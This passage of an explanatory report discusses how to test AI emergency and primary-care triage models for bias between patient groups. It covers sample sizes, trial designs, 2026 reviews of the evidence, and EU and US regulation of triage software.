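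Choosing comparisons in advance matters because there are so many possible ones. Five measures and four pairs of groups give 20 comparisons. Even if the model had no effect, about one of them would be statistically significant by chance, and a developer could publish only that one.

### How many patients a test needs

KATE's test set contained 145 patients who belonged at level 2. If 15% of them came from one group, that would be 22 people. Suppose the model scored 80% of them correctly. The margin of error for a proportion *p* among *n* patients is roughly

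1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is about 17 percentage points. The model's true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from 63% to 97%. Halving the margin would take four times as many patients.

Detecting a difference between two groups takes more. Suppose a model undertriages 30% of level 2 patients in one group and 20% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. The number of patients required in each group is then about

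7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

All 290 must be patients who truly belong at level 2, and such patients made up only a fifth of KATE's test set. The researchers would therefore need about 1,450 records from each group, or 2,900 in total, four times the size of that test set. If they drew records at random instead, and the group with more undertriage made up 15% of patients, they would need more than 6,000. Picking equal numbers from each group would leave clinicians far fewer records to score by hand. KATE's developers had far more records than either total, so the main constraint was probably the clinicians' time.

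Even 290 patients per group would show only that the model's errors are unequal. Showing that its gap is smaller than the nurses' gap takes more patients. Suppose nurses undertriage 30% of group B and 20% of group A, while the model undertriages 20% of both. If these errors include 10% of patients in each group whom both the nurses and the model undertriage, the study needs about 385 level 2 patients per group. If the nurses and the model triage separate sets of patients, the study needs about 540 per group in each set, or nearly three times as many people in total. Using the same patients for both requires fewer people because neither the nurses nor the model can get easier cases by chance.

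Smaller subgroups make this harder. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives a template for reporting sensitivity for each combination of ethnicity and deprivation. The counts below are the paper's invented example, and the last column shows the margin of error each count implies.

| Group | Urgent patients | Identified | Sensitivity | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
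| White, least deprived | 200 | 180 | 90% | 4 points |
| White, most deprived | 180 | 150 | 83% | 5 points |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 70 | 78% | 9 points |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 55 | 69% | 10 points |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Looking at ethnicity or deprivation alone would have understated the difference. The template's rule is to investigate if the largest gap exceeds 5 points or if any group's sensitivity is below 80%.

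That 5-point threshold is too strict for groups of this size. If the true sensitivity were 85% in all four groups, the largest gap would still average nearly 7 points by chance. A breach could prompt a closer look, and Alamoudi and colleagues do advise considering the intervals, but a hospital that treated every breach as proof of bias would usually be wrong. It would need about 900 urgent patients per group to reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 85%.

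### A trial that could show an effect on care

Even with all this evidence, hospitals would need a controlled trial, preferably one that randomizes whole departments, to show that patients get fairer care once nurses have the model.

Showing the advice on randomly chosen visits is easier, but it works less well for measuring effects on waiting times and outcomes, because patients in one department compete for the same beds. If the advice moves one patient up the queue, another patient, who may be in the comparison group, waits longer. Nurses may also learn from the advice and apply it to patients for whom it isn't shown.

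In a stepped-wedge trial, every department starts without the tool and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. For example, 20 departments could begin with the model running silently, recording scores that nobody sees. Every two months, nurses in four more departments, chosen by lottery, would start to see the recommendations, until all 20 departments have them after ten months. For most of the trial, researchers could compare departments with and without the tool in the same season. They could also use the silent scores to compare the model with nurses on the same patients.

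A study's main result should be the change in the gap between groups, both in undertriage and in an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as the time to treatment for a stroke or a serious infection. The study should also report deaths by group, though they may be too rare to support a conclusion.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose nurses undertriage 30% of urgent patients in a group that makes up 15% of visits, and 20% of other urgent patients. If a fifth of all patients belong at level 2, a simple two-arm trial would need about 95,000 visits to detect a halving of that gap. If the trial counted only undertriage of critically ill patients, who make up 2.5% of visits, it would need about 760,000. The TriageGO study, for comparison, covered about 175,000. The required numbers would be higher still because these estimates ignore differences between departments. If the tool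 narrows the gap in some departments but not in others, the trial needs more departments, because adding visits from the same three helps very little.

Alamoudi and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials for AI triage in general practice, and many of the difficulties they list also apply to emergency departments. Staff move between sites and take what they have learned with them. Hospitals make other changes during the rollout, and demand can jump unexpectedly. Researchers also have to link records from different services to find out what happened to patients afterwards.

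Where randomization isn't feasible, they suggest a controlled interrupted time series. Researchers measure the gap repeatedly, for instance monthly, before and after a hospital adopts the tool, and do the same at similar hospitals that don't adopt it. If the gap departs from its earlier trend at the adopting hospital but not at the others, that is much better evidence of an effect than TriageGO's simple before-and-after comparison.

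In their October 2026 review, Ashour and colleagues found no completed randomized trial of an AI triage model in an emergency department. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization's registry platform and the usual databases, with updates through December 2025, so their review would not include a trial that is still running or that began in 2026. The one randomized trial they included, from 2014, tested telephone triage in general practice, without AI. It randomized whole practices, so randomizing by site is workable for triage. Kaiser Permanente's planned rollout would suit a stepped design if Kaiser chose the order of departments by lottery.

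### What the 2026 reviews found

Published work is far from this standard. Of the 27 studies that Ashour and colleagues reviewed, only 14 tested machine learning models for triage, and the rest covered telephone and video triage, symptom checkers and other software. They also assessed the methods of 14 prediction-model studies and rated the risk of bias as low in one, unclear in seven and high in six. The selection of patients and inputs was generally sound. The problems were mostly in the analysis, where many studies did not report calibration properly or test the model at other hospitals.

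Four of the studies allowed a direct comparison with conventional triage for predicting critical illness, and the model's AUC was higher in each, by 0.065 to 0.120. This is good evidence that models can rank adult patients by risk better than conventional scales, at least when risk is judged by the care patients later received. It doesn't show whether the models are less biased between groups, because few studies reported results by group.

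The reviewers tried to fill the gap by projecting how many missed emergencies AI triage might prevent in each group. They relied largely on the TriageGO equity study and left false alarms out of the cost estimates for each group. Yet for patients overall, they projected 45 to 120 more false alarms and 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits. If most of those false alarms occurred in one group, its members would undergo more unnecessary tests, which a count of prevented misses would not show.

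There is even less evidence from primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies of real patients, from Finland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees that patients used themselves. None tested a machine learning system, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about models like KATE.

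None of the four studies reported accuracy by age, sex, race or any other social characteristic, although three had recorded patients' age and sex and one had recorded race. The Dutch study checked whether satisfaction with the app varied by age and sex, but not whether the accuracy of its advice did.

Analyzing the existing data by group might not have helped much. The four studies recruited 7,043 people, but only 1,303 contributed to the pooled accuracy estimates. In the American study, the only one with data on race, the tool was tested against whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Only 16 did, too few to compare by race. The tool had identified 14 of them, a sensitivity of 87.5% with an interval from 62% to 98.5%. Alamoudi and colleagues also point out that agreement with a clinician or with later care is only a stand-in for safety. The studies reported no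 serious harm caused by the tools, but none was designed to measure it.

### What the law requires

Some of the main European and US rules on triage software require efforts to find and reduce bias, but none requires a developer to show that a model is less biased than nurses.

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of AI that prioritizes emergency department patients without performing a clinical assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, but the law does not set a maximum gap between groups.

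These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date may apply to many triage tools, because draft guidelines quoted in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) place triage software in the second group if it qualifies as a medical device and needs an outside body's approval. The draft is non-binding and has no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

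A tool already on the EU market when the duties start will be exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The July regulation also makes audits easier by letting organizations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Such data is specially protected in the EU, and the original Act gave this permission only to the systems' developers. Hospitals and other users may process the data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The extension explicitly creates no obligation to run such checks.

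In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include triage software. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty covers KATE and TriageGO because both use age and sex. It would not cover a model that used none of the listed characteristics, even if its other inputs were strong proxies for race, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

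In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision support tools in place. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule remains in force. It is less clear how actively the government will enforce it. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that the health department had changed its priorities, reorganized, and taken down several online guides to compliance.

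The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside that category. The software must not analyze medical images or continuous signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must also work with medical information, support a clinician's decision without dictating it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation.

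Triage software might meet the first condition, because under the guidance, routine vital signs taken at a single visit generally don't count as a continuous signal. Whether it meets the third is harder to judge. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed, but left it in at least one place. Under the guidance, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours also remains a device subject to FDA oversight. A tool like TriageGO, which predicts emergency surgery within 12 hours of a care decision, looks closer to that example than to the long-term risk calculators that the FDA is willing to leave unregulated. The guidance is non-binding and doesn't address which other FDA requirements apply to software that does count as a device.
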